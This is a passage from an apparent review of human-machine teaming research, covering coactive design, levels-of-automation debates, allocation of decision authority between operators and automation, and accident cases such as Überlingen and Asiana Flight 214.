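The choice of height and speed is a hard dependence whether the program or the photographer makes it, because the program stores the limits and the photographer knows the lens. If the designer lets the program choose, the photographer has to be able to tell it what the camera needs, and it has to show her the planned height and speed next to the limits. The plan must appear early enough for her to respond, say two minutes before the target. She also needs a command that changes the height within the limits without altering the rest of the route.

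The photographer is the better performer for the final check because she knows what the picture was meant to show. She may miss slight blur on a small screen, but the program can measure it and warn her. The warning is useful only if it arrives while the drone is still near the target and she can order another pass.

The program can hold height and speed alone, but it depends on the photographer to judge when she has a good picture. A designer who only assigns tasks would miss this dependence. If the program can't detect that she has her picture, it has to circle for a fixed time, which wastes fuel on easy targets and may be too short for difficult ones. The table therefore yields one more requirement, that the program be able to detect this during the pass, and a button marked "picture taken" would be enough to meet it.

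A designer would not get this requirement from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A program that flies the pass and reports afterwards is at level 7. It stays at level 7 if the designer adds the button, because the program still decides when to leave. The scale covers who decides and what the computer tells the person, but not what the computer needs to learn from her. The later four-stage model could show that a person supplies some of the information, but not which information or when.

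The table is limited by what the people filling it in know about the work. An analyst who has never watched a photographer at work might write "no help possible" in the crucial cell, and the button would disappear from the design. The table also grows quickly as the team does. Two members need four ratings per subtask and three need nine, so bringing the navigator back would raise the total here from 20 to 45, less any arrangements the designer rules out. Every relationship the designer supports also takes some of the crew's time. Johnson and colleagues say they do not directly address the cost of coordination, the last of Klein's ten challenges, although they expect the analysis to direct effort to where it is most useful.

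### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The best-documented use of the method is by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson worked, in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge. This was the opening round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition to develop robots for disaster work, and it took place entirely in simulation. An operator controlled a humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt.

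IHMC's analysis of picking up the hose led the team to divide the work differently for different subtasks. The robot had to keep its own balance because an operator half a second behind can do little to stop a fall, so the team put a lot of effort into the walking software. The operator recognised the hose, which was easy for a person, so the team did not have to write recognition software that it expected to be less reliable. The team supported both the robot and the operator in positioning the hand, because either could do it but neither did so reliably.

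The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the live picture. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back, and did so 34 times in the five hose runs.

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one and replaying it. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the recording and see each action before it happened. They still had to abandon the recording and make a new one after any error. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. During the competition, the operator used 50 such scripts in the hose runs and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed,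 and the team recovered every time.

IHMC came first among 26 teams, with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attribute IHMC's score to its ability to recover from trouble.

The result shows that a team using coactive design can build an excellent system, but not how much the method contributed. The method's developers also built the entry. Every team controlled the same simulated robot, but the teams had different programmers, operators and walking software as well as different design methods, and the ranking can't separate these influences. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have developed the same features without coactive design. They claim instead that it provides a repeatable procedure and a reasonable set of criteria for judging a design.

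The history of the grasping script comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the team and the task stayed much the same while the operator's means of seeing and correcting changed. It supports the principle that an operator should be able to observe and redirect automation. The case for the table is weaker, since the team gave up full replay only after repeated failures, which they could have used the table to anticipate. The team was also gaining experience over the same period, and Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the earlier versions. They say the competition entry built on earlier unmanned aircraft work funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but report no results from that work.

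### Are levels of automation any use to designers?

Coactive design began partly as a criticism of older models. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because they neglect interdependence. The wider debate intensified in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an essay by David Kaber with replies from other specialists. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms that Kaber acknowledged: designers should not use some levels at all, levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they don't address the right design question.

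Kaber thought the answer was better levels of automation. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarised the proposal that each level should come with a description of how people respond to it, so that designers can see the likely consequences for performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. His example was the scale for automated cars from SAE International, an engineering society. At level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, Kaber's version gives the driver more to do in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber also argued that levels are handy and that they are the best human factors can offer designers, who shouldn't discard them before they have a replacement.

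Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions isn't useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. More detailed levels would also need more data on human performance. They quoted Price, who wrote in 1985 that the necessary data did not exist and "probably never will", and three decades later they saw no sign that the field could collect it.

Jamieson and Skraaning also examined the studies behind an influential meta-analysis of the effects of automation. Only four of its 18 studies used participants who were not students, and in one of those, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. They put the results of these four in a table and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The table has 15 correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness, and 12 of them are zero.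 This is a fair warning against applying laboratory results to a reactor, but it doesn't show that automation has no effect there. The ranking behind these correlations counts only statistically significant differences, so a study with too few participants to detect an effect also produces a zero.

Several airlines based policies on a fixed scale of automation levels, then dropped those policies after some experience. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off in many combinations, and these combinations don't fall into a single order from low to high automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. In support of levels, Kaber could point to SAE's adoption of them for cars. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency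 braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect the speed and steering that the scale is supposed to cover.

While developing plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had also needed to decide whether operators should deal with many separate machine agents or with a single one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should hold the dialogue with the machine or it should take place where the whole crew could hear it. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels of automation. An interdependence table doesn't answer them either, but it has a column for each crew member, so a designer who fills it in has to consider who needs to hear the machine.

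Other replies fell between the two positions. Sheridan, who helped create the ten levels, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and automation, and expected the design of large systems to depend on experience and trial and error. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the levels in the original paper were never meant to guide design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

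Kaber later suggested that designers start with levels, to identify feasible divisions of work and project their effects, then use coactive design to work out the details and return to it once they have a prototype to test. This order is sensible, and in proposing it Kaber concedes that levels alone can't specify how people and machines will interact. But it doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection, that the models are bad at projecting the effects of a level in complex workplaces. Ruscio and colleagues (2024) still propose levels as a structured way to plan how tasks move between people and automation during work.

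Jamieson and Skraaning were also wary of replacing levels with another single idea, such as teamwork. Coactive design has met less contrary evidence, partly because it makes fewer predictions. Models based on levels predict how operators will perform, and experiments can contradict those predictions. An interdependence table gives designers a list of things to build, and they learn whether those were the right things only when a crew uses them.

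## Who leads: authority, initiative and responsibility

An interdependence table shows who needs to see and redirect whom, but not whose decision stands when two crew members disagree. If the photographer orders the drone lower just as the flight program starts to climb over a hill, one of them has to override the other, perhaps within seconds.

Leading a team involves at least four jobs: setting the goal, assigning the tasks, starting each action (which researchers call taking the initiative), and answering for the result. The captain of a small human crew may do all four, but in a human-machine crew they are easily split between people and machines. Suppose a drone sent to photograph a bridge hits a power line. A commander picked the bridge, scheduling software sent the drone, and the flight program began the descent. The commander answers for the crash even though she played no part in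 the descent. A designer therefore has to specify the locus of authority (who may make or overrule a decision) for each decision separately.

### People decide, with two exceptions

O'Hara and Higgins say that reactor operators should generally hold authority over the automation, which is also the normal rule for aircraft and weapons. Under this rule, the operator has the right to make the final decision and to redirect or stop the machine while it acts. She has this authority because she will have to answer for the result and may know something that nobody programmed into the machine, for instance that the valve it is about to open is under repair.

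This assumes the operator can act in time. Designers make exceptions when a person has failed to act and disaster is seconds away, or when a person would take too long to work out what to do.

The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014 to deal with the first kind of case. The computer continuously compares the path the aircraft would follow in an immediate emergency pull-up with a stored map of the terrain. It takes the controls only when the safety margin between that path and the ground is nearly gone. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and gives control back once the aircraft is clear. In 2016 it did this over Arizona for a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover.

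The engineers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. If it acted earlier, it would interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots would switch it off. Pilots can also override it. The system can fail if the map lacks an obstacle, or if the aircraft is already where no pull-up can save it. The machine has authority over one manoeuvre for a few seconds, under a condition that engineers can calculate in advance and for a goal that hardly anyone would dispute.

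Collision avoidance between two airliners is harder, because it works only if both crews obey the same source. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled one of his collision warnings and his main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the aircraft would meet and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the onboard collision-avoidance computers, which coordinate to send one aircraft up and the other down, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

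The Boeing's crew followed their machine's instruction to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that their machine's instruction was to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller didn't know about the machines' instructions because the machines send nothing to the ground, so he depended on the pilots to tell him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio too late to help.

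The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, so the machine was not simply right and the man wrong. Two authorities issued reasonable orders for the same few seconds, and each crew obeyed a different one. German investigators found that the international and national rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots, who usually still move the controls, must follow the machine's instruction even when it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears of such a manoeuvre must not try to change it. Because he has no authority over the aircraft during the encounter, the rule also relieves him of responsibility for keeping it apart from others until the encounter is over.

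### Approval before action

Outside emergencies, the simplest arrangement is fixed human command. The machine acts when a person orders it to, and hands the task back when it has finished or reached a limit. This fails when orders don't come quickly enough, because the person is busy, the radio link has dropped or, as happened over Arizona, the person is unconscious.

Under an approval scheme, the machine prepares an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Waiting for approval is harmless when the action is labelling a photograph, but it would make a ground-collision avoidance system useless. An overloaded operator may also approve everything without reading it, in which case the machine in effect decides, even though she formally keeps the authority.

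Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared several of these schemes. In their simulation, 41 people each supervised four drones in a search for soldiers along four routes, and then chose the route without enemies for a convoy. The drones flew themselves, photographed what they found and, in three of the four conditions, helped to classify it as friendly, enemy or neutral. They were scripted agents with fixed errors: in each mission they missed two targets and, when they classified at all, gave two wrong labels. Every participant flew a five-minute mission under each condition:

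- *Manual:* the participant chose and confirmed every label.
- *Advice:* a message said what the drone "thinks" the target is, and the participant chose and confirmed the label.
- *Consent:* the drone had already selected a label, which the participant confirmed or changed.
- *Veto:* the drone selected and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards.

| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
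| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both outperformed manual and advice on the first three measures and did not differ significantly from each other. But under veto, participants corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues took this as a sign of complacency and recommended consent for identifying targets.

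Under both advice and consent, the participant saw the drone's recommendation and had the last word, and nothing went on the map until she confirmed it. Under consent, the drone's messages were worded slightly differently and the menu already showed its choice. These changes improved accuracy by four percentage points and reduced workload by about a tenth. Authority stayed with the participant, so it can't explain the improvement. The likely reason is that consent saved her a step, and several participants complained that under advice they still had to do all the classifying.

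The evidence for preferring consent to veto is weaker. It rests on four planted errors per mission, and there were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions. Trust ratings hardly differed, but the researchers had excluded six people whose trust or distrust scores were far from average, which makes a difference harder to find.

### Acting unless someone objects

The name "veto" also overstates the participant's control, because the drones in this condition acted first and informed the participant afterwards. That puts them at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, one level past a timed veto. This works for a label on a map, which the participant can correct later.

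In a true veto scheme, the machine announces an action, starts a countdown, and goes ahead if nobody objects. Silence gives the machine authority to act, but the operator may be silent because she agrees, because she has not seen the message, or because the link failed when she objected. The time limit matters as much as the right to object. If each of four drones announces an action every 30 seconds, their operator has seven and a half seconds to judge each one, provided she does nothing else.

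Releasing a weapon is a clear example of an action that nobody can correct afterwards. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots fly a simulator while holding a flight path, responding to warning lights and gauges, and destroying targets on the ground. Automation helped only with the targets. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot fired. In the fully automated version, the computer also fired.

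Pilots held the flight path best with full automation, less well with partial automation and worst when they did everything by hand. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the trigger, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 with full automation. Hancock's explanation is that pilots can safely look away if nothing will fire without their consent, but keep their eyes near the targets if the computer may fire at any moment. On this account, an approval step can free some of the operator's attention even though it also takes some.

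Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The timings don't settle this, because each version was better at one task and a half-second gain on a gauge isn't clearly worth more than steadier flying. The planted errors support the conclusion more strongly. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. With full automation, the pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and they missed the error only once, but the computer had already fired by the time they noticed it. A pilot who controlled weapon release could have used the same observation to prevent the shot.

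### Authority that moves during the task

A fixed division of authority between operator and machine suits some moments of a mission better than others. An operator watching one drone may want to approve every label, but may prefer to leave that task to the machine when three more drones arrive. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published between 2004 and 2021, distinguishes adaptive automation, where the machine changes its own share of the work, from adjustable automation, where the person changes it.

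Suppose the software takes over labelling when more than five pictures have waited for a minute, and gives it back when fewer than two are waiting. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the job from switching repeatedly between the operator and the software. But the length of the queue doesn't show why pictures are waiting. The operator may be unable to keep up, or she may be taking care over a difficult picture or have stopped labelling to talk to a pilot in trouble. When the queue shortens, the software returns the job to her, even if she is still talking to the pilot.

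Other triggers for transferring control have different weaknesses. A request from the operator is the clearest, but she has to notice that she needs help when she is busiest. A time limit keeps the work moving, but the machine may have to act without enough information. Fong's robot, for example, decided for itself when nobody answered its question. A physical event, such as an aircraft nearing the ground, is easier to measure than a person's workload, which is one reason ground-collision avoidance systems can take control and return it so cleanly.

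Hancock considered cycling a task between person and machine problematic because the operator has to give up the task, take it back and pick up where the machine left off. During each handover, there is a risk that both will act or that neither will. Human pilots guard against this with a fixed exchange, in which one announces that the other has control and the other confirms it. A machine that takes over silently gives no such confirmation.

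The review found that researchers had mostly studied arrangements in which people and machines negotiate who does what, and had studied adjustable and adaptive automation much less. It describes a proposal by van Diggelen and colleagues for a crew without a permanent leader, in which a machine leads for a limited time when the others need it to. The crew would have to agree on how the machine starts and stops leading.

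### Machines that assign the work

The same review found no study of a crew with a machine in command. The closest well-controlled experiment, reported in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), gave a machine just one of a commander's jobs. Each participant worked with a wheeled robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, on a small assembly line for a Lego model. The team had eight kits of parts to fetch, inspect and build. The people could fetch and build, while the robot could only fetch. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

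Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all 16 subtasks. In another, participants chose their own subtasks and the robot divided the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot used a scheduling algorithm that looked for a balanced division of the work, put the subtasks in order and checked the deadlines. It repeated this 25 times with different divisions and kept the best result. Participants took about five minutes to assign all the subtasks and about two to choose their own.

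Participants preferred the robot to assign all the work, although the researchers had expected them to like this least and the middle arrangement best. The more authority participants had over the assignments, the less smoothly the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. They also tended to monopolise the robot's time and to give themselves too much of the work.

In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot, worked at its pace and pretended to draw up schedules with pen and paper, though the same algorithm produced them. Participants valued the human colleague more than the robot overall, but giving the robot authority over the schedule raised their opinion of it more than giving the human the same authority did.

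This is good evidence that people will accept a machine's division of a short, well-defined job, but it is little evidence about machine leadership as a whole. The experimenters had set the goal. In all three arrangements, the scheduling software told each worker when to start, so even participants who assigned every task never had the initiative. Nobody was held responsible for the quality of the Lego model. The algorithm also had advantages it would lack in many workplaces, since the experimenters had timed each worker beforehand and nothing broke down. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators, using rules of thumb, sometimes produced better plans than optimisation algorithms.

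Willingness to follow a machine may also depend on the stakes. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) cite a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where a machine directed the people. This doesn't contradict the Lego result, because the Lego builders had tried working under a machine, while the cadets were only imagining it. But the two results suggest that a factory experiment is a poor guide to what soldiers will accept.

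In a newer experiment, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), players believed that an AI manager had judged their performance and picked the best of them for a bonus. The choice was random, and the manager assigned no work, so the experiment is about how people see a machine that judges them. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had people lead teams of AI agents instead. Those who did well with the agents also tended to improve the human groups they led, and they asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. This may help employers select human leaders, but it doesn't test an AI leader.

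*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) puts a language model in charge, but only of other language models. In one comparison, the coordinator read the team's answers in each round, wrote guidance to every member and decided whether to continue. With one model, Gemma 4 31B, which could not repair its own errors, this made the results 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points worse than a simple vote among the members. Where the team needed no coordination, the coordinator made little difference. A fluent model with no further structure was therefore not a competent leader, even of other language models. None of these experiments shows how an operating crew would perform under an AI leader. The Lego study, which used a scheduling algorithm that predates language models, remains more relevant to that question than its age suggests.

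### Does authority need responsibility?

Many people object to a machine leader because it can't answer for what it does. On this argument, giving it authority is unsafe.

Ground-collision avoidance is a counterexample to the argument. The system bears no responsibility, yet pilots are safer because it can take the controls. Engineers made it cautious by choosing and testing the conditions for a pull-up, and they can explain those conditions to an accident inquiry. This works because the task is narrow enough that they could think through nearly every case. An AI system that runs a whole mission will meet situations its designers never considered, so the argument is much stronger for such a system.

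The reverse arrangement, in which a person is held responsible for something she couldn't prevent, is harder to defend. Hancock expected it to cause mental strain, because research on stress links strain to responsibility without control. But on both of his questionnaires, pilots reported no higher workload when the computer fired for them than when they fired themselves. The trials lasted only four to six minutes and used simulated targets, so the result can't rule out strain over a real deployment. Even without strain, the arrangement is hard to defend, because the pilots who saw the wrong weapon fire knew enough to prevent a mistake but had no way to do so.

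People may even take on more blame when their partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes this and tests it by asking people to imagine approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague, then rate their own responsibility for a bad outcome. Imagining a loan decision is very different from operating a weapon or a reactor, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, an operator's willingness to accept blame would be poor evidence that she had been in control.

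A more defensible principle is to hold people responsible only for decisions they had a real chance to influence, either on the spot or earlier, when designing the machine or deciding to use it. The rule change after Überlingen fits this principle, as do designs that let an operator refuse a machine's action while there is still time.

### Cooperation and collaboration in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to turn such differences into categories that manufacturers can apply. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that teams with them, and more advanced automation, and it divides teaming into two sublevels.

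In human-AI *cooperation*, level 2A, the system helps the user achieve the user's goal. It follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, works under the user's direction, and reports on its decisions and actions. The user and system don't need to share situation awareness, and communication is not a central capability. In human-AI *collaboration*, level 2B, they work towards a shared goal and build the solution together. They must be able to share situation awareness and change both the strategy and the division of tasks as they work, so communication is essential.

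EASA gives the user full authority in cooperation but only partial authority in collaboration. Procedure software that runs a fixed sequence and stops at set points would count as cooperation. A flight program that discusses a new height with the photographer and revises the route would be closer to collaboration, if it could follow what she was trying to do.

The distinction is useful because it is based on the freedom to change the plan rather than the machine's intelligence. Its weak point is the word "partial", because a designer still has to specify which decisions the user may overrule, and when. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation.

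### Meaningful human command

Military debates have centred on "meaningful human control", a proposed condition for using autonomous weapons. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions tend to share: trained operators who understand the system, a way for them to intervene in time, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and clear accountability. They think the idea is too demanding for a battlefield, because constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it slows down machines that armies want for their speed.

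Hepworth and colleagues propose *meaningful human command* instead. The term comes from Devitt (2023), who used it for directives that a commander issues in advance, as a patient leaves instructions about future medical care. They tie it to mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The human commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk. The machine chooses its actions within them, and may pass parts of the mission on to other machines. Of the four jobs, the commander keeps the goal and the responsibility, and gives up much of the task assignment and the initiative.

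In a fictional example of how this would work, a soldier is badly wounded, helicopters can't land, and the commander assigns an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to hospital. It offers her three routes with different speeds and risks of detection. She picks the middle one, asks it to put concealment before speed, and tells it to notify her with a recommendation if a route change would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and simply informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life. She approves when the message gets through.

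The example is a fair illustration of why a commander might want to delegate, but it is weak evidence because Hepworth and colleagues chose how it would end. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly satisfy four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues rely on this story to raise all four to "yes", with qualifications for two. No one has yet built the vehicle or tested whether it would interpret a commander's intent correctly. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust can't be mutual, since the vehicle can't trust the commander, and they list shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem.

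They also argue that fears of a "responsibility gap" are overstated, because a machine's deployment always follows from a chain of human decisions. That is true, but it may still be that nobody in a long chain could have foreseen a particular action. The commander in the story had set a limit and asked for a message, without saying whether the vehicle should wait for a reply or what it should do if none came. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a choice she learned about when the vehicle was already partway round the tree.

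## Keeping the machine's behaviour predictable

The commander in the rescue story would have had less to worry about if she had known what the vehicle does when nobody answers its messages. Before it left, she could have told it whether it was allowed to take a detour if it got no reply. Anyone who gives a machine orders in advance has to predict how it will carry them out.

The machine also has to predict what its human teammates will do. *Mutual predictability* means that each crew member can foresee the others' next actions well enough to plan around them. Klein and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that in closely connected work, people can plan their own actions only if they can predict everyone else's. Skilled teams do this through shared knowledge and habits of coordination developed over long experience together.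 For example, a photographer might ask for a second pass whenever the sun is behind the target. A pilot who has flown with her for a year saves some fuel for it, but a flight program with no record of her habits plans a route that uses all the fuel, and she finds out when it refuses her request.

### Repeatable behaviour can still surprise people

A machine is repeatable if the same inputs always produce the same action, and foreseeable if a person can tell in advance what it will do. Engineers can check repeatability by running the machine twice on the same inputs, but foreseeability also depends on who is watching and what that person knows. A program that combines forty sensor readings to pick a route may be repeatable even though no pilot could work out its choice in her head. A taxi driver may take a different route each time, but her passenger can still foresee that they will arrive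 at the station.

Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis suggested three ways to make a machine easier to foresee, which Joe and colleagues summarise. In a drone crew they might look like this:

1. *Pair simple, visible actions consistently with inputs.* The "hold" button always makes the drone circle to the left at its present height, whatever it was doing before.
2. *Give people access to the causes and rules behind its behaviour.* The pilot can look up that the drone turns for home when its fuel falls below 30 percent.
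3. *Make its purpose, capability and reliability known.* The photographer knows that engineers built the target-recognition software for daylight and that it misses one vehicle in five at dusk.

Consistent pairing helps even an operator who doesn't know how the machine works. Access to the rules helps only if there are few enough to remember or look up in time. If the photographer knows how reliable the machine is, she knows when to look for herself, though she still can't predict what the software will do with a particular vehicle.

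Sycara and Lewis observed that people find a machine harder to monitor and evaluate as it gains flexibility and autonomy. In their 2014 chapter, the National Academies recommended making a machine's targets, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to those who work with it. This contradicts the advice developers sometimes receive to build systems that people barely notice.

### Mode confusion on the approach to San Francisco

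Consistent pairing fails when a machine has several operating modes, because the same input has different effects in different modes. *Mode confusion* is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in. It contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and in a set of slides, *Operational Factors*.

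The pilot flying was training as a captain on the 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing. The weather was clear enough to land by eye. The trainee had never landed this way outside a simulator without a glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path. The autothrottle was supposed to control the speed by adjusting engine thrust.

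1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal path. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. In this mode the system flies towards an altitude that the crew has set, and the altitude they had set was above them. The aircraft began to climb.
2. The pilot had not announced the new mode. The instructor was probably occupied with the wing flaps, and he did not notice it.
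3. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.
4. The pilot asked for his flight director, which displays steering guidance, to be off. By an informal custom at Asiana, crews switched both pilots' directors off and then turned the instructor's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have left "hold" and kept the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. The two switches were never off together.
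5. At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, so the number on the display was briefly correct. But the engines were idling and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the approach, and they continued.
6. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. At 90 feet and 110 knots the instructor called out "speed" and added power. The aircraft could no longer climb away, and it struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

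In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the NTSB traced the loss of speed control to the pilot's faulty mental model of how the autopilot and autothrottle work together. He expected his first selection to make the aircraft descend, and he did not foresee that his correction would switch off automatic speed control.

The autothrottle nevertheless behaved very consistently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years. NTSB officials were concerned that neither Boeing's nor Asiana's manuals fully explained the system, and a board member said it had confused other pilots too. Asiana argued that its pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed. The airline had an interest in blaming the design,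 but KQED reported that American and European regulators had also warned Boeing about the problem.

The system also failed to predict what the pilot wanted. The "hold" mode suits a pilot who moves the levers to set the thrust himself. This pilot moved them to stop a climb and still counted on help with his speed. The system could not tell these intentions apart because both can lead to the same hand movement.

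Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The NTSB's probable cause statement begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent and includes their poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in breaking off the approach. The NTSB lists the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, along with fatigue and training. If the crew had watched the airspeed indicator, they could have saved the aircraft without knowing anything about "hold".

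### When automation fails by working

Nothing in the autothrottle had broken, so whether it failed depends on the definition of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly. Counting only malfunctions of the automation itself excludes many real accidents, but the term explains very little if it covers every human misunderstanding.

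Skraaning and Jamieson sort automation failures into three groups, which Skraaning (2024) sets out in full in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*. *Elementary* failures are faults in the automation's own hardware, programming, control logic or power supply. *Systemic* failures come from how the automation fits into the larger system. For example, a sensor may feed it bad data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or a controller may compensate so well for a broken component that nobody sees the damage. *Human-automation interaction breakdowns* include hidden modes, misleading advice and designs that block an operator's critical action. Skraaning and Jamieson list human and organisational slips separately, such as inadequate training and mistaken mental models.

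Skraaning's main example is the 737 MAX. In his reading, its automation worked "flawlessly and according to the design intentions", and it failed by becoming uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. This makes prediction harder than Sycara and Lewis's three ways suggest. Imagine a pilot who has memorised every rule in the flight software. She sees a level horizon and predicts that the software will do nothing. The software receives a false reading of a steep climb and pushes the nose down, as its rules require. To foresee this, she would have to know the sensor's reading as well as the software's rules.

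The boundaries between the groups are debatable. The Asiana flight involved both an interaction breakdown (a mode change that nobody noticed) and an item from the separate list of slips (a pilot's mistaken mental model). Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects to that separation because a poor mental model may result from the design, or from training that can't keep up with design changes. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on how well the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. That question is more urgent than classification for a pilot about to be surprised.

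Skraaning and Jamieson instead intended their classification to make experiments more realistic. It exposes a gap in existing experiments, since Kanaan and Donmez's 2024 review of vehicle automation research found only two studies that had used a systemic failure. Loft, who runs laboratory experiments on automation, conceded in the same year that participants usually meet a fixed number of failures at random moments. This lets them learn only how often the machine fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and experienced operators learned to tell when they would need to step in. Laboratory results may therefore understate how well people can foresee a machine's failures after working with it for months.

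Researchers at Halden in Norway have begun to test systemic failures directly. Individual operators run a simulated small reactor in which the automation keeps working towards its set goals without detecting faults in the plant, and masks those faults from the operator. IFE (2025), the institute behind the work, listed a second experiment in the series on its published programme for a May 2025 meeting. Testing operators one at a time makes the effects of the automation easier to isolate, but it leaves out the colleagues who might have caught the problem.

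### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

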